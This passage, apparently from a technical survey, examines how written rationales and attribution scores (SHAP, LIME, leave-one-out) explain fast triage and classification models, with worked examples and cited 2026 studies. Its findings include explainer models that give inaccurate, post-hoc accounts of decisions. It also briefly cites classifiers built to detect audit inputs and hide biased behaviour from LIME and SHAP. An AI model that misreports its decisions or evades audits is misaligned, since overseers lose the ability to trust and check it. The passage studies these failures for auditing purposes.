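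The table gives this rate for a model with 7 billion parameters, along with a score for predicted sentence lengths. An exact prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 10 months scores 0.61 when the court imposed 12.

| Training | Teacher's reasoning | Sentence score | Counterfactual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | none | 0.211 | 0.43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | forward | 0.422 | 0.61 |
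| Full method | answer first | 0.522 | 0.60 |
| Full method | forward | 0.551 | 0.83 |

The order of the teacher's reasoning affected counterfactual consistency about as much as the reinforcement learning stage. With answer-first reasoning, the full method did no better on this measure than supervised fine-tuning with forward reasoning.

These models write their own reasoning before they answer, so the figures do not measure how well a teacher can explain a separate fast model. The test also measures only outcomes, so a model could respond correctly to a changed injury grade even if its written steps did not affect the sentence it predicted. Kang and colleagues take the 0.83 as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction, but a direct test would have to change the reasoning itself. They acknowledge that the teacher's rationales may be post-hoc, since the teacher still sees the judgment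 when it reasons forwards.

A hospital could use this idea by asking its teacher model to list the symptoms, then what they might indicate, then the danger of delay, and finally the priority. This would probably improve the medical arguments, but it would give the teacher no more information about the student.

### What the case and the decision cannot reveal

Suppose a hospital has two possible students, built like the models in the two-cue example. One relies only on facial droop, and the other only on arrival by ambulance. For the stroke patient, who has both cues, each gives "immediate" a probability of 0.95.

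Let $E(x, y, u)$ be the text that an explainer writes for the note $x$ and the decision $y$, where $u$ stands for the random numbers used in sampling the words. If two students $D_1$ and $D_2$ both answer $y$, then

$$E(x, D_1(x), u) = E(x, y, u) = E(x, D_2(x), u).$$

The explainer writes the same text for both students, whatever the value of $u$. This completes the proof, which holds for any prompt and for an explainer of any intelligence, including the teacher that trained the students. Giving the explainer the exact probability instead of only the answer doesn't change the result for this patient, because both students return 0.95.

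This puts a ceiling on how often the text can be right. Consider the claim that the student would also have answered "immediate" if the patient had walked in. It is true of the student that relies on the droop and false of the one that relies on the ambulance. Let the explainer assert the claim with probability $a$ and deny it with probability $b$, where $a + b \le 1$. Both numbers are the same for both students. If the hospital is using the student that relies on the droop with probability $\pi$, the explainer is right with probability

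$$\pi a + (1 - \pi)\, b \;\le\; \max(\pi,\ 1 - \pi).$$

When the two students are equally likely, no explainer of this kind can do better than chance. When $\pi = 0.9$, an explainer that always attributes the decision to the droop is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every student that relies on the ambulance, and those are the students the engineer needs to find. A rationale of this kind can be true, and a well-informed explainer may often guess correctly, but a reader cannot tell from the text when the guess is wrong. A label-blind explainer is even more limited, because it writes the same text for two students that give different answers.

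To do better, the explainer needs information that differs between the two students. One edited note is enough here. If the note said the same patient had walked in, one student would return 0.95 and the other 0.05. Measurements of the network's internal activity could also distinguish the students. The training data alone could not, but anyone who noticed there that the two cues always occur together would know which edit to try.

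The same proof applies to an explainer that has seen the student's answers to a thousand edited notes. It will write the same text for any two students that gave the same answers to all thousand. More edits rule out more of the possible accounts of how the student decides, but only if they change one fact without changing the others that normally occur with it.

Seeing probabilities also helps users detect weaker dependencies. *Label Forensics* (2025) considers an investigator who can send a text classifier any sentence but gets back only a label. If removing the ambulance from a note lowers the probability of "immediate" from 0.94 to 0.80, this investigator sees no change. Users of decision models can see the drop because these models return the probabilities.

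### Writing from evidence about the student

An explainer can start from measurements of the student. The software first sends the student edited versions of the note, or computes attributions. It then gives the results to a reasoning model and asks for a short account of them. For the stroke patient, the edited notes might produce these invented figures:

| Version of the note | Probability of "immediate" |
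|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 |
| Without facial droop | 0.90 |
| Without slurred speech | 0.91 |
| Patient walked in | 0.35 |

The reasoning model could then write, "The answer depended mainly on his arrival by ambulance. Removing either symptom made little difference." Arrival by ambulance is a poor medical reason for the answer, but the engineer can check both sentences against the table, and they reveal the fault she was looking for. The table doesn't show what would happen if both symptoms were missing, so the text should not include the claim that the symptoms had no influence.

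Most existing systems of this kind work from attributions, often computed with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six recent systems that turn SHAP scores into prose, which is much easier to read. In *NEURON* (2026), clinical narratives scored 0.793 for how easily a reader could make sense of them, compared with 0.270 for the raw SHAP output. The narratives covered features that made up 94% of the total attribution.

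But the model that writes the prose can distort the evidence. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, school classes and law school admission. Each prompt contained the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP scores. They checked whether each narrative correctly described those features as raising or lowering the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 71.2%.

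In 86% of the mistakes, the rationale presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. In the data on promotions, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the rationale that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. When all three features pointed towards a good outcome, two of the models invented a problem, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

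*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar failure in one loan application. According to the attributions, the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture all lowered the risk, but in the narrative all three raised it. Of the narrative's four checkable claims, only the one about renting a home was right.

These errors tend to favor reasons that sound sensible, so they are most likely where a student behaves strangely. Suppose the attributions show that the student relied on the nurse's initials, K.L., at the end of the note. A writer biased towards medical reasons may omit the initials and mention the droop, so the engineer would not get the information they needed. The results of Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that stronger models are much less likely to do this.

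Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract the claims from a finished narrative, then compares them with the SHAP table. If nothing conflicts, the system reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". But this comparison cannot detect whether the table itself misrepresents the student. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes an explainer that puts keyword matches and two kinds of attribution into words. The paper recommends using these explanations only as diagnostic aids, because nobody had measured whether they were true of the classifier.

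### Training a network to explain

Developers can also train a separate network to write the rationales, using cases paired with example explanations, usually written by people. A hospital might ask its nurses to give a one-sentence reason for each of several thousand past decisions. The trained network would then receive the stroke patient's note and the student's answer, and write a reason similar to those the nurses gave.

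Such a network can take the student itself as an input. *WeNLEX* (2026), an explainer for chest X-ray classifiers, computes its text as $g(x, \hat y, f)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $f$ is the classifier. Developers can freeze the classifier or train it together with the explainer. Joint training changes the classifier, so a hospital that wants to explain the one it already uses would have to freeze it.

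*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) compares a trained explainer that reads only text with one that also receives a classifier's internal representation. Four annotators judged whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote a short reason for each label. The classifier learned to predict each annotator's labels. The text-only explainer, called post-hoc, received the passage, the statement, information about the annotator, and the classifier's probabilities written out as numbers. For the other explainer, called prefixed, a small network converted the classifier's internal representation into vectors and placed them in front of the text input.

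| Explainer | Word overlap with the annotators' reasons | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Prefixed | 24.0 | 53.4 |

The differences are small, and the test set had only 50 items, so Sarumi and colleagues treat them as indicative. Both measures compare the texts with what people wrote, so neither shows whether a text correctly explains the classifier's decision.

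In one example, the passage attributed most productivity growth to investment in information technology, while the statement attributed it to investment in the financial sector. The post-hoc explainer argued that the passage contradicts the statement, and added, "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)". If these numbers follow the order of the labels in the prompt, the classifier favoured "neutral" and the explainer argued for a different label.

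The prefixed explainer has information that could distinguish two students with different dependencies, but its training doesn't reward using it that way. Suppose a hospital trains one on its nurses' reasons, using both the student that relies on the droop and the student that relies on the ambulance. For the stroke patient, the nurse's sentence about a possible stroke is the correct output in both cases, so the explainer gets the lowest loss by writing that sentence for both students. To learn to report the difference, it would need training examples in which the correct text depends on the student, such as descriptions based on each student's answers to edited notes.

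### When teacher and student disagree

A label-blind teacher will sometimes reach a different answer from the student, and these cases are valuable. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the student is right about 900 and the teacher about 920, as follows:

| | Patients | Student right | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 890 | 860 | 97% |
| Different answers | 110 | 40 | 36% |

The student makes 100 mistakes, and the disagreements expose 70 of them. In the other 30 cases, both models make the same mistake. If the hospital asked for label-conditioned rationales instead, the nurse would get arguments for all 100 wrong answers. A distilled student may well share more mistakes with its teacher than with an unrelated model, so the model that writes the best medical arguments is not necessarily the best one for catching the student's mistakes.

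Many systems must automatically handle conflicts between a rationale and a decision. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The software sampled each decision from the model's probabilities separately from the text, so the rationale sometimes argued for the other option. This happened in 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions for which other agents could see the rationales. The software discarded these rationales and requested new ones that fitted the decisions. It obtained a new rationale for 11.0% of the 92,874 decisions and left the rationale blank for the other 16.2%.

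Magistrali and Shani describe the replacement texts as post hoc justifications. Their rule was reasonable for an experiment that needed matching reasons, but it would be a bad one for a hospital. Conflicts were especially likely when the probabilities were close to even, so a hospital that followed the rule would tend to produce post hoc justifications for its most doubtful decisions. The nurse would have no way to tell these from the other rationales.

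For the woman with the aching jaw, it would be better to show that the models disagree. The screen could report that the fast model answered "can wait" and that a second model answered "immediate" because jaw pain with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack. It should attribute the medical argument to the second model and offer no defence of the first. The hospital could also follow the more urgent answer until a doctor has seen her, since an unnecessary early examination usually does less harm than a missed heart attack. The drawback is that the student was right in 40 of the 110 disagreements above, and nurses who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

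If a patient's family later asks why the fast model answered "can wait", the hospital would have to run the model on edited versions of her note and report which changes affected its answer.

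## Finding what a fast model's decision depends on

Suppose the fast model's answer for the woman with the aching jaw changes from "can wait" to "urgent" when her note says she came by ambulance instead of walking in. Then the original answer depended on her having walked in. Showing this takes both answers, because an answer depends on a detail if changing the detail changes the answer.

Attribution methods make such comparisons systematically. They send the model many versions of a note with different words removed, and use the probabilities it returns to score each word. This doesn't require the network's weights, so an outsider can also use these methods on a hosted model such as Jev.

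### Three ways to score a word

Suppose a note has $M$ words. Let $z$ be a list of $M$ zeros and ones, where $z_i = 1$ keeps word $i$ and $z_i = 0$ removes it. Write $x_z$ for the note that remains, $y^*$ for the model's answer to the full note, and

$$v(z) = p(y^* \mid x_z)$$

for the probability of that same answer after the removal. The full note is $v(\mathbf{1})$ and the empty one is $v(\mathbf{0})$.

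Leave-one-out removes one word at a time. The score of word $i$ is the resulting fall in probability,

$$\phi_i = v(\mathbf{1}) - v(\mathbf{1}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{-i}$ keeps every word except $i$. This takes $M + 1$ requests.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes random sets of words and fits a simple additive formula to the results. The scores are the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ that, together with a constant $\phi_0$, minimise

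$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_i \phi_i^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D(z)$ measures how far the shortened note is from the full one. The weight $\pi(z)$ falls as $D(z)$ grows, so versions closer to the original count more. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and the term with $\alpha$ penalizes large scores.

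KernelSHAP, published by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, fits the same additive formula without the penalty and with different weights. For a version that keeps $|z|$ words, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the full and the empty note, so the formula must match $v$ exactly for both. The scores therefore add up to $v(\mathbf{1}) - v(\mathbf{0})$. With these weights, the scores are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the change in probability from adding that word to the note, averaged over all the orders in which the words could be added.

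A small invented case shows how the methods differ. Treat "facial droop" and "slurred speech" as the only two removable parts of the stroke patient's note, and suppose that either symptom is enough for the student:

| Symptoms left in the note | Probability of "immediate" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.94 |
| Droop only | 0.90 |
| Slurred speech only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives each symptom $0.94 - 0.90 = 0.04$. For KernelSHAP, the droop contributes 0.80 if it is added first and 0.04 if it is added after the slurred speech, so its score is the average, 0.42. The slurred speech also gets 0.42, and the two scores add up to $0.94 - 0.10 = 0.84$.

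For LIME, set $\alpha = 0$ and give the full note a weight of 1, each note with one symptom a weight of 0.5, and the note with neither a weight of 0.1. The two symptoms play the same role, so the fit reduces to a straight line through the probabilities for zero, one and two symptoms, with total weights of 0.1, 1 and 1. Its slope is the score of each symptom:

$$\phi = \frac{2.78 - 3 \times 1.85 / 2.1}{5 - 3^2/2.1} \approx 0.19.$$

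For the same symptom in the same note, leave-one-out gives 0.04, LIME gives 0.19 and KernelSHAP gives 0.42. All three values are calculated correctly. They differ because leave-one-out measures the effect of one small change to the full note, while KernelSHAP averages over all the combinations. LIME falls in between because it gives little weight to the note with neither symptom.

Now suppose a different student needs both symptoms and returns 0.10 if either is missing. KernelSHAP again gives each symptom 0.42, the average of 0 and 0.84. Its scores are therefore identical for two students that would treat a patient with only a facial droop very differently. To separate them, we can calculate an interaction for the pair,

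$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{droop}) - v(\text{speech}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

It is $-0.76$ for the student that needs either symptom and $+0.84$ for the student that needs both. A negative value means the two facts can substitute for each other, and a positive value means they work together.

### Saturation

Leave-one-out also underestimates the effect of cues when the probability is already close to 1, because even a considerable loss of evidence then lowers the probability only slightly. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, show this loss more clearly because they measure the evidence for an answer on a scale without an upper limit. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example with two redundant cues, where removing one lowers the log-odds from +4.5 to +2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

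If removing the other cue then lowered the log-odds by another 1.7, to +1.1, the probability would be 0.750. The same loss would now lower the probability by 0.19 instead of 0.05. Researchers call this flattening near 0 and 1 saturation. Someone who removed only one cue at a time would see two small changes and could conclude that neither cue mattered. Decision models are especially prone to this problem because their top probability is often above 0.95.

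One remedy is to apply KernelSHAP to the log-odds instead of the probabilities. This reuses the model's answers, so it needs no further requests. But log-odds exaggerate differences near zero. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0002 are practically the same, but their log-odds differ by 1.6, almost as much as the loss in Delaunay's example. Log-odds are also infinite at exactly 0 and 1, so Delaunay raises probabilities below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and lowers those above 0.9999 to 0.9999.

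### An audit of seven decision models

Delaunay tested this remedy in an audit of seven open decision models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters, using five benchmarks of 300 cases each. Two test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, one tests whether they recognise attempts to hijack an AI system, one consists of synthetic triage notes, and one contains artificial rules with known trigger words.

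Each KernelSHAP explanation used 512 versions of the input. On the five faster models tested, this took 13 to 54 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. A 4-billion-parameter language model that reasoned in writing took about 18 to 29 seconds for one answer, so 512 answers would take roughly two and a half to four hours. The speed of decision models makes running this many queries practical, although 54 seconds is still too long for a nurse waiting for a triage decision.

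The word scores cover six of the models and 100 inputs. Delaunay checked them by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. For the smallest Qwen-based model, Tev1-0.8B, the average fall on triage notes was 0.46 with LIME's ranking, 0.45 with KernelSHAP's, 0.43 with leave-one-out's and 0.06 with a random ranking. Switching KernelSHAP to log-odds did not consistently help on natural text.

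One of the triage notes closely resembles the stroke example. A 31-year-old man has had sudden facial droop and slurred speech for 40 minutes. He also wears reading glasses, has seasonal allergies, and arrived by ambulance because a relative insisted. Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care.

| Method | Five highest-scoring words, in order |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
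| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| KernelSHAP | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

Removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01, so leave-one-out ranked the words by tiny differences and placed "glasses" and "insistence" high on the list. The other methods found the stroke signs, but all three also put "ambulance" among the top five words, and KernelSHAP put it second. Delaunay had deliberately added the ambulance sentence as an alarming detail with no diagnostic value. An engineer could check this result by changing "by ambulance" to "on foot" and sending the note again.

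Across the triage notes that Tev1-0.8B classified correctly, 48–56% of the top-scoring words, depending on the method, were part of the planted clinical indicators, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. For the larger models, the share was 51–58%. This share measures how plausible the scores are, not how faithful. Leave-one-out had the highest share for Tev1-0.8B even though its scores were less faithful in the removal test.

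A related method, *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), shows how supporting evidence differs from actual influence. It applies leave-one-out to whole sentences and table rows, then trains a probe to predict the resulting scores from the network's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. The probe needs no extra passes and is 33 to 36 times faster than leave-one-out. For 20 of 24 models, its top-ranked passage matched human-marked evidence more often than leave-one-out's did, and it often found the right passage even when the model's answer was wrong.

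Cheng and colleagues say they are looking for evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. Highlighting that evidence helps the nurse check an answer quickly, but it could mislead an engineer investigating a mistake, because the model might not have made the mistake if it had used the right passage properly.

### Rules with known trigger words

Nobody knows for certain which words in a natural note a model relied on, so Delaunay also built cases where the answer is known. The question in each case included a rule, such as classifying the patient as "immediate" if the note mentions the code word "saffron". The note described something minor, such as sunburn. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed these rules in 85–96% of cases, but Laya-421M almost never did. Delaunay computed word scores only for cases where the model followed the rule.

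The next table shows what share of the top-scoring words were real code words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Either of two | 64% | 74% | 98% | 99% |
| Any of three | 66% | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Both of two | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

Leave-one-out fails when any one word is enough, as in the worked example. KernelSHAP finds the code words for every kind of rule, but its scores don't show which kind of rule connects them. Delaunay therefore took the five highest-scoring words, ran the model on all 32 combinations of them, and computed the interaction of each pair. The following figures show how often this identified both the right words and the right kind of rule.

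| Rule | From probabilities | From log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds help with either-or rules because they undo the flattening of probabilities near 1. They do worse when the rule requires both words, because the probability is close to zero whenever one is missing, and small differences there become noise in the log-odds. Testing both words together, each word alone, and neither word, with the rest of the note removed, gave the right sign in 98–100% of cases, so an engineer doesn't need to know in advance which kind of rule applies.

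The audit also tested whether these findings help another model predict decisions it has not seen. Delaunay gave four models a note and a summary of the explanation, but not the rule, and asked them to predict Tev1-0.8B's answer. Of the 55 notes, 30 contained only some of the code words.

| Predicting model | No explanation | Word scores | Word scores and pair signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 98.2% |
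| Nimble-9B | 74.5% | 80.0% | 96.4% |
| Gemma4-8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Tev1-4B | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

Word scores alone helped very little. With the pair signs added, Gemma4-31B went from 0 to 10 correct on the ten notes that contained just one of two required words. The other Gemma model barely improved and Tev1-4B did not improve at all, so a correct explanation is useful only to a reader that can apply it. This was a small test of one student with artificial rules, and real decisions probably involve more than two words at a time.

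### Shortcuts and the wording of the question

Word scores describe one input, but engineers also need to find patterns in a model's decisions across a whole class of inputs. HANS, one of the benchmarks in the audit, contains sentence pairs that test whether models rely on overlapping words. For example, "If the nurse called, the doctor left" contains all the words of "The nurse called" but does not imply it.

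Laya-421M was the most accurate of the seven models on ordinary sentence pairs, at 96%. In 86 HANS pairs, as in this example, one sentence contains the other as a clause but does not imply it. Laya-421M got only 16% of these pairs right and Tev1-0.8B only 21%, while the five larger models got 73–95%. The ordinary pairs did not reveal the small models' shortcut because relying on overlap usually gives the correct answer there.

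The wording of the question also mattered. When Delaunay asked whether a patient required immediate care, the larger models answered yes for 72–100% of patients in the middle urgency group, for whom the benchmark's correct answer was no. Limiting "immediate" to life-saving resuscitation removed these false alarms in every larger model Delaunay retested. But Tev1-4B still made 34 errors in 300 cases. With the false alarms gone, nearly all of these must have been patients who did need resuscitation, so the new wording replaced false alarms with more dangerous errors.

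The confidence value that some software reports alongside the probabilities also doesn't show what a decision depended on. In the version of the Ollama software that Delaunay used, this value was the top probability on a different scale, and an earlier version used another formula. With three options and a top probability of 0.896, the two formulas could give 0.844 and 0.632 for the same decision.

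Other parts of the audit tested the models under less favourable conditions. Misspelling 20% of the longer words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points. At the default threshold, the detection rate for attempts to hijack an AI system ranged from 11% for Tev1-0.8B to 96% for Clef-27B. A reasoning model did badly because it ran out of its token allowance on 39% of the attacks, and the test counted each missing answer as "benign".

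### Option order and questions in the same request

Besides the note, a decision model's input includes the list of options and perhaps other questions, which a rationale about facial droop would never mention. Attribution methods that only remove words from the note can't detect the influence of these other inputs either, so an engineer has to vary them separately.

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options and counted how many answers changed. Averaged over five datasets, 5.3% of answers changed for Jev 1.13, 13.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 30.6% for Laya. For the open model Qwen3-8B, order mattered most when separate yes-or-no questions about each option showed that the model was unsure. Even then, the probability it gave its top choice from the full list stayed above 90%, so a user would not have noticed the uncertainty.

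Some of these effects have a clear direction. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) reports that reversing the order of the options changed 23% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' answers about rows of data. Across the three tasks, 92–100% of the changed answers moved to the option now listed first. If a hospital lists "immediate" first, some patients may get that answer partly because of its position.

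Overall accuracy often hides the problem. According to *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), the set of cases that two versions of Jev got wrong grew by 27–29% over eight orderings, while accuracy stayed nearly the same and different patients were affected each time. However, in six of seven comparisons in *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), decision models that also handle images changed their answers less often than the general-purpose models they came from.

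Adding an irrelevant option can change the odds a fast model gives between the other options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports that adding a single option to a question typically changed Jev 1.13's odds between the correct answer and its closest rival by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7. Adding an unrelated news topic had an effect even though it received at most 0.1% of the probability.

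Developers can remove some of these influences by design. Huang and colleagues first score each option alone, then compare the best few, putting each one in every position in turn. On two open models, shuffling the options changed no answers, and accuracy was similar to that of simpler averaging except on reasoning questions. *Prism-1* (2026) describes a network in which no option can affect another's score.

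Questions sent in the same request can also influence each other. When Delaunay sent a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question together instead of separately, 15.2% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers changed. An unrelated question about whether the text was in English had almost no effect, so the other question's content mattered, not just the request's length.

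Not every model has this problem. Rajput and colleagues found no measurable effect in Jev, even with 128 extra questions. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) found that 19 of 21 open models answered each question independently of the others, and traced Nimble's behaviour to a prompt that shows it every question in the request. *Narrow Decision Models* argues that nobody can audit a model's answers one question at a time if those answers depend on which other questions were asked. A hospital that sends several questions together should therefore test them together.

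### Deleted words and unnatural notes

A common objection to these methods is that deleting words produces text unlike anything the model will receive in use. If a triage note is reduced to "There is sudden and speech that started ago", the model's answer might change because the sentence is broken rather than because the symptom is missing.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) shows that this happens. The language model Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items in three sentence-comparison tasks when the nouns were removed. On complete text, the models tested gave their most common answer to only 51–64% of items. If a triage model similarly defaults to "can wait" when it reads broken text, every word that keeps the note readable will seem to support "immediate". Delaunay's removal test doesn't rule this out, because it also deletes words.

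Deletion also lets a dishonest developer hide bias, because a program can recognise the unnatural inputs that deletion produces and behave differently on them. Delaunay cites 2020 work in which Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used this method to conceal biased behaviour from LIME and SHAP.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) addresses this by having a language model replace the words with fluent alternatives. It beats ordinary LIME by 34–135% on the paper's main measure across tasks such as sentiment and toxicity. But the replacements take more computation to produce and can vary from run to run, and a fluent replacement can add a new fact. If "facial droop" becomes "a mild headache", the answer may change because of the headache. For a short triage note, an engineer can write the important edits herself and check that each one changes only what she intended.

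Small effects are also hard to measure on hosted models. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Rajput and colleagues found that identical requests often return slightly different numbers. The leave-one-out effects in the stroke note were all below 0.01, so rounding and random variation could easily hide them. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) found that tests of word combinations could still detect redundant evidence despite the rounding, but no method they tried gave reliable error margins for a single word's effect.

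### Are word scores reasons?

A more basic objection is that a list of scores doesn't give a reason for the decision. A score of 0.105 for "droop" doesn't show whether the model responded to a symptom of stroke or to a word that often appears in urgent notes, and a score of 0.146 for "ambulance" doesn't show whether the ambulance would affect the decision without the symptoms.

The additive formula behind the scores can also fit badly. On yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs, Delaunay found that it typically explained about 3% of the variation in the probabilities, or 33% when fitted to the log-odds instead. Brom and Weigang found at most a weak relation between a model's confidence and the faithfulness of its explanation.

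Defenders of attribution can accept most of this. The scores measure what the answer depended on, and they narrow a 50-word note to a few words that deserve closer tests. Pair interactions then show how those words combine, and rewording a symptom shows whether the model responds to its meaning. In the planted-rule experiment, that extra step let two of the four models predict decisions that word scores alone had not helped them predict.

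This reply works for the engineer, who can keep sending edited notes. It helps a patient's family less, because they would receive the scores but couldn't run further tests. They need someone to explain the findings in words, and that explanation can again be wrong about the model.

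## Checking a written rationale against the model it describes

A reasoning model might write to a stroke patient's family that the fast model answered "immediate" because of the patient's facial droop and slurred speech. This implies that the fast model would have been less confident without those symptoms, and that anything the rationale left out mattered less. Anyone who can run the fast model on more notes can check both claims.

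Most published experiments test a model's explanations of its own answers. Most of the same procedures still work when a teacher explains a separate student's answers, because they require only the rationale and the student's answers.

### Changing the facts

In the simplest test, the engineer lists the facts that the rationale cites and those it omits or calls irrelevant. She changes them one at a time, sends each edited note to the student, and records the new probability. If the rationale is faithful, changing the cited facts should change the probability, and changing the others should not.

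In the invented figures from earlier, removing either symptom barely lowered the probability of "immediate", while changing the arrival from ambulance to walk-in lowered it from 0.94 to 0.35. Each symptom's effect could be small because the other is enough to keep the probability high, so she also removes both. If the student still returns 0.87, the symptoms barely mattered, and the rationale is wrong to cite them and to omit the ambulance.

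Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the same gap for language models that explained their own answers. They compared the concepts that an explanation implied had influenced the answer with the concepts that actually had. Some explanations hid the influence of a bias on a social bias task, and some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers to medical questions.

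An edit can also supply a fact described as missing in a rationale. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested six open language models this way, again on their own reasons. Each model read short profiles of several candidates, chose one as the answer to a question, and named a fact missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall*, noting that its profile did not mention the director's death. The model chose that film after Rastogi added a year of death to the profile. An unrelated sentence of about the same length did not have this effect.

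When three of the models chose among four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases where the unrelated sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7 cases. This difference was significant after correction for twelve comparisons (p = 0.021), but it was not significant for the other three models, or for the same three when they chose among six candidates. The experiment was designed for a different comparison, which put the same two sentences in the profile of a candidate the model had never mentioned. That comparison was not significant either (p = 0.24).

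The strongest result is that where an edit is placed can affect the choice even when the edit is unrelated to the stated reasons. With six candidates, an unrelated sentence moved the choice only when it was in the rejected candidate's profile in 36 cases, and only when it was in the unmentioned candidate's profile in 9 (p = 0.0008). An engineer who edits a triage note should also try an irrelevant change of similar length in the same place, and count only the difference between the two effects.

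The software that reads the answers needs checking too. In Rastogi's experiment, an early version of this software mistook a rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant results instead of four. A decision model avoids this error because it returns its answer in a fixed format.

### Removing the cited evidence and keeping only that evidence

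Two related tests treat the cited facts as a group. Write $R$ for the cited part of the note, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the note without it, and $x^{R}$ for a note that contains nothing else. If $p$ is the student's probability for its original answer, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x^{R}).$$

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020. A rationale scores well if its comprehensiveness is high, because the student's prediction depended on the cited facts, and if its sufficiency score is low, because those facts alone are enough to keep the probability high.

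Suppose a rationale cites only the facial droop, and the droop and the slurred speech are the only removable parts of the note. The two students from the attribution example, one needing either symptom and the other needing both, then get opposite results:

| Student | Without the droop | With only the droop | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either symptom | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
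| Needs both symptoms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The rationale does well on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness for the student for which either symptom is enough, and the reverse is true for the student that needs both. "Because of the facial droop" could mean that the droop was necessary or that it was enough. Comprehensiveness tests only the first meaning, and sufficiency only the second.

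Neither test can check a reason that is not in the note. "Treatment is time-critical" is general medical knowledge, so there is nothing to delete. *FaithLM* (2024) instead adds the opposite of the reason to the input. In the paper's example, a language model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. It answers no, with the rationale that similar poles push each other away. When the input includes the false statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the answer changes to yes. The score is the change in the model's output.

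FaithLM gives a language model a question and the target model's answer, and asks it for the reason behind the answer. This is close to a teacher explaining a student's decision. If adding the opposite of that reason to the input changes the target's answer, the target may have relied on the original reason, or it may only be responding to the new statement. For example, if a triage note includes the sentence "Strokes do not need urgent treatment", even a student that had relied on the ambulance might lower its probability of "immediate". An engineer can check for this by also adding the opposite of a reason she knows the student did not use. If that changes the answer too, the test is measuring how easily added statements change the student's answers.

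### Defending the opposite decision

For the woman with the aching jaw, the student answers "can wait". An explainer given this answer can defend it, as before, by noting that she walked in and has no chest pain. The engineer then tells the explainer that the student answered "immediate" and asks for reasons again. This time the explainer cites the woman's age, nausea and jaw pain.

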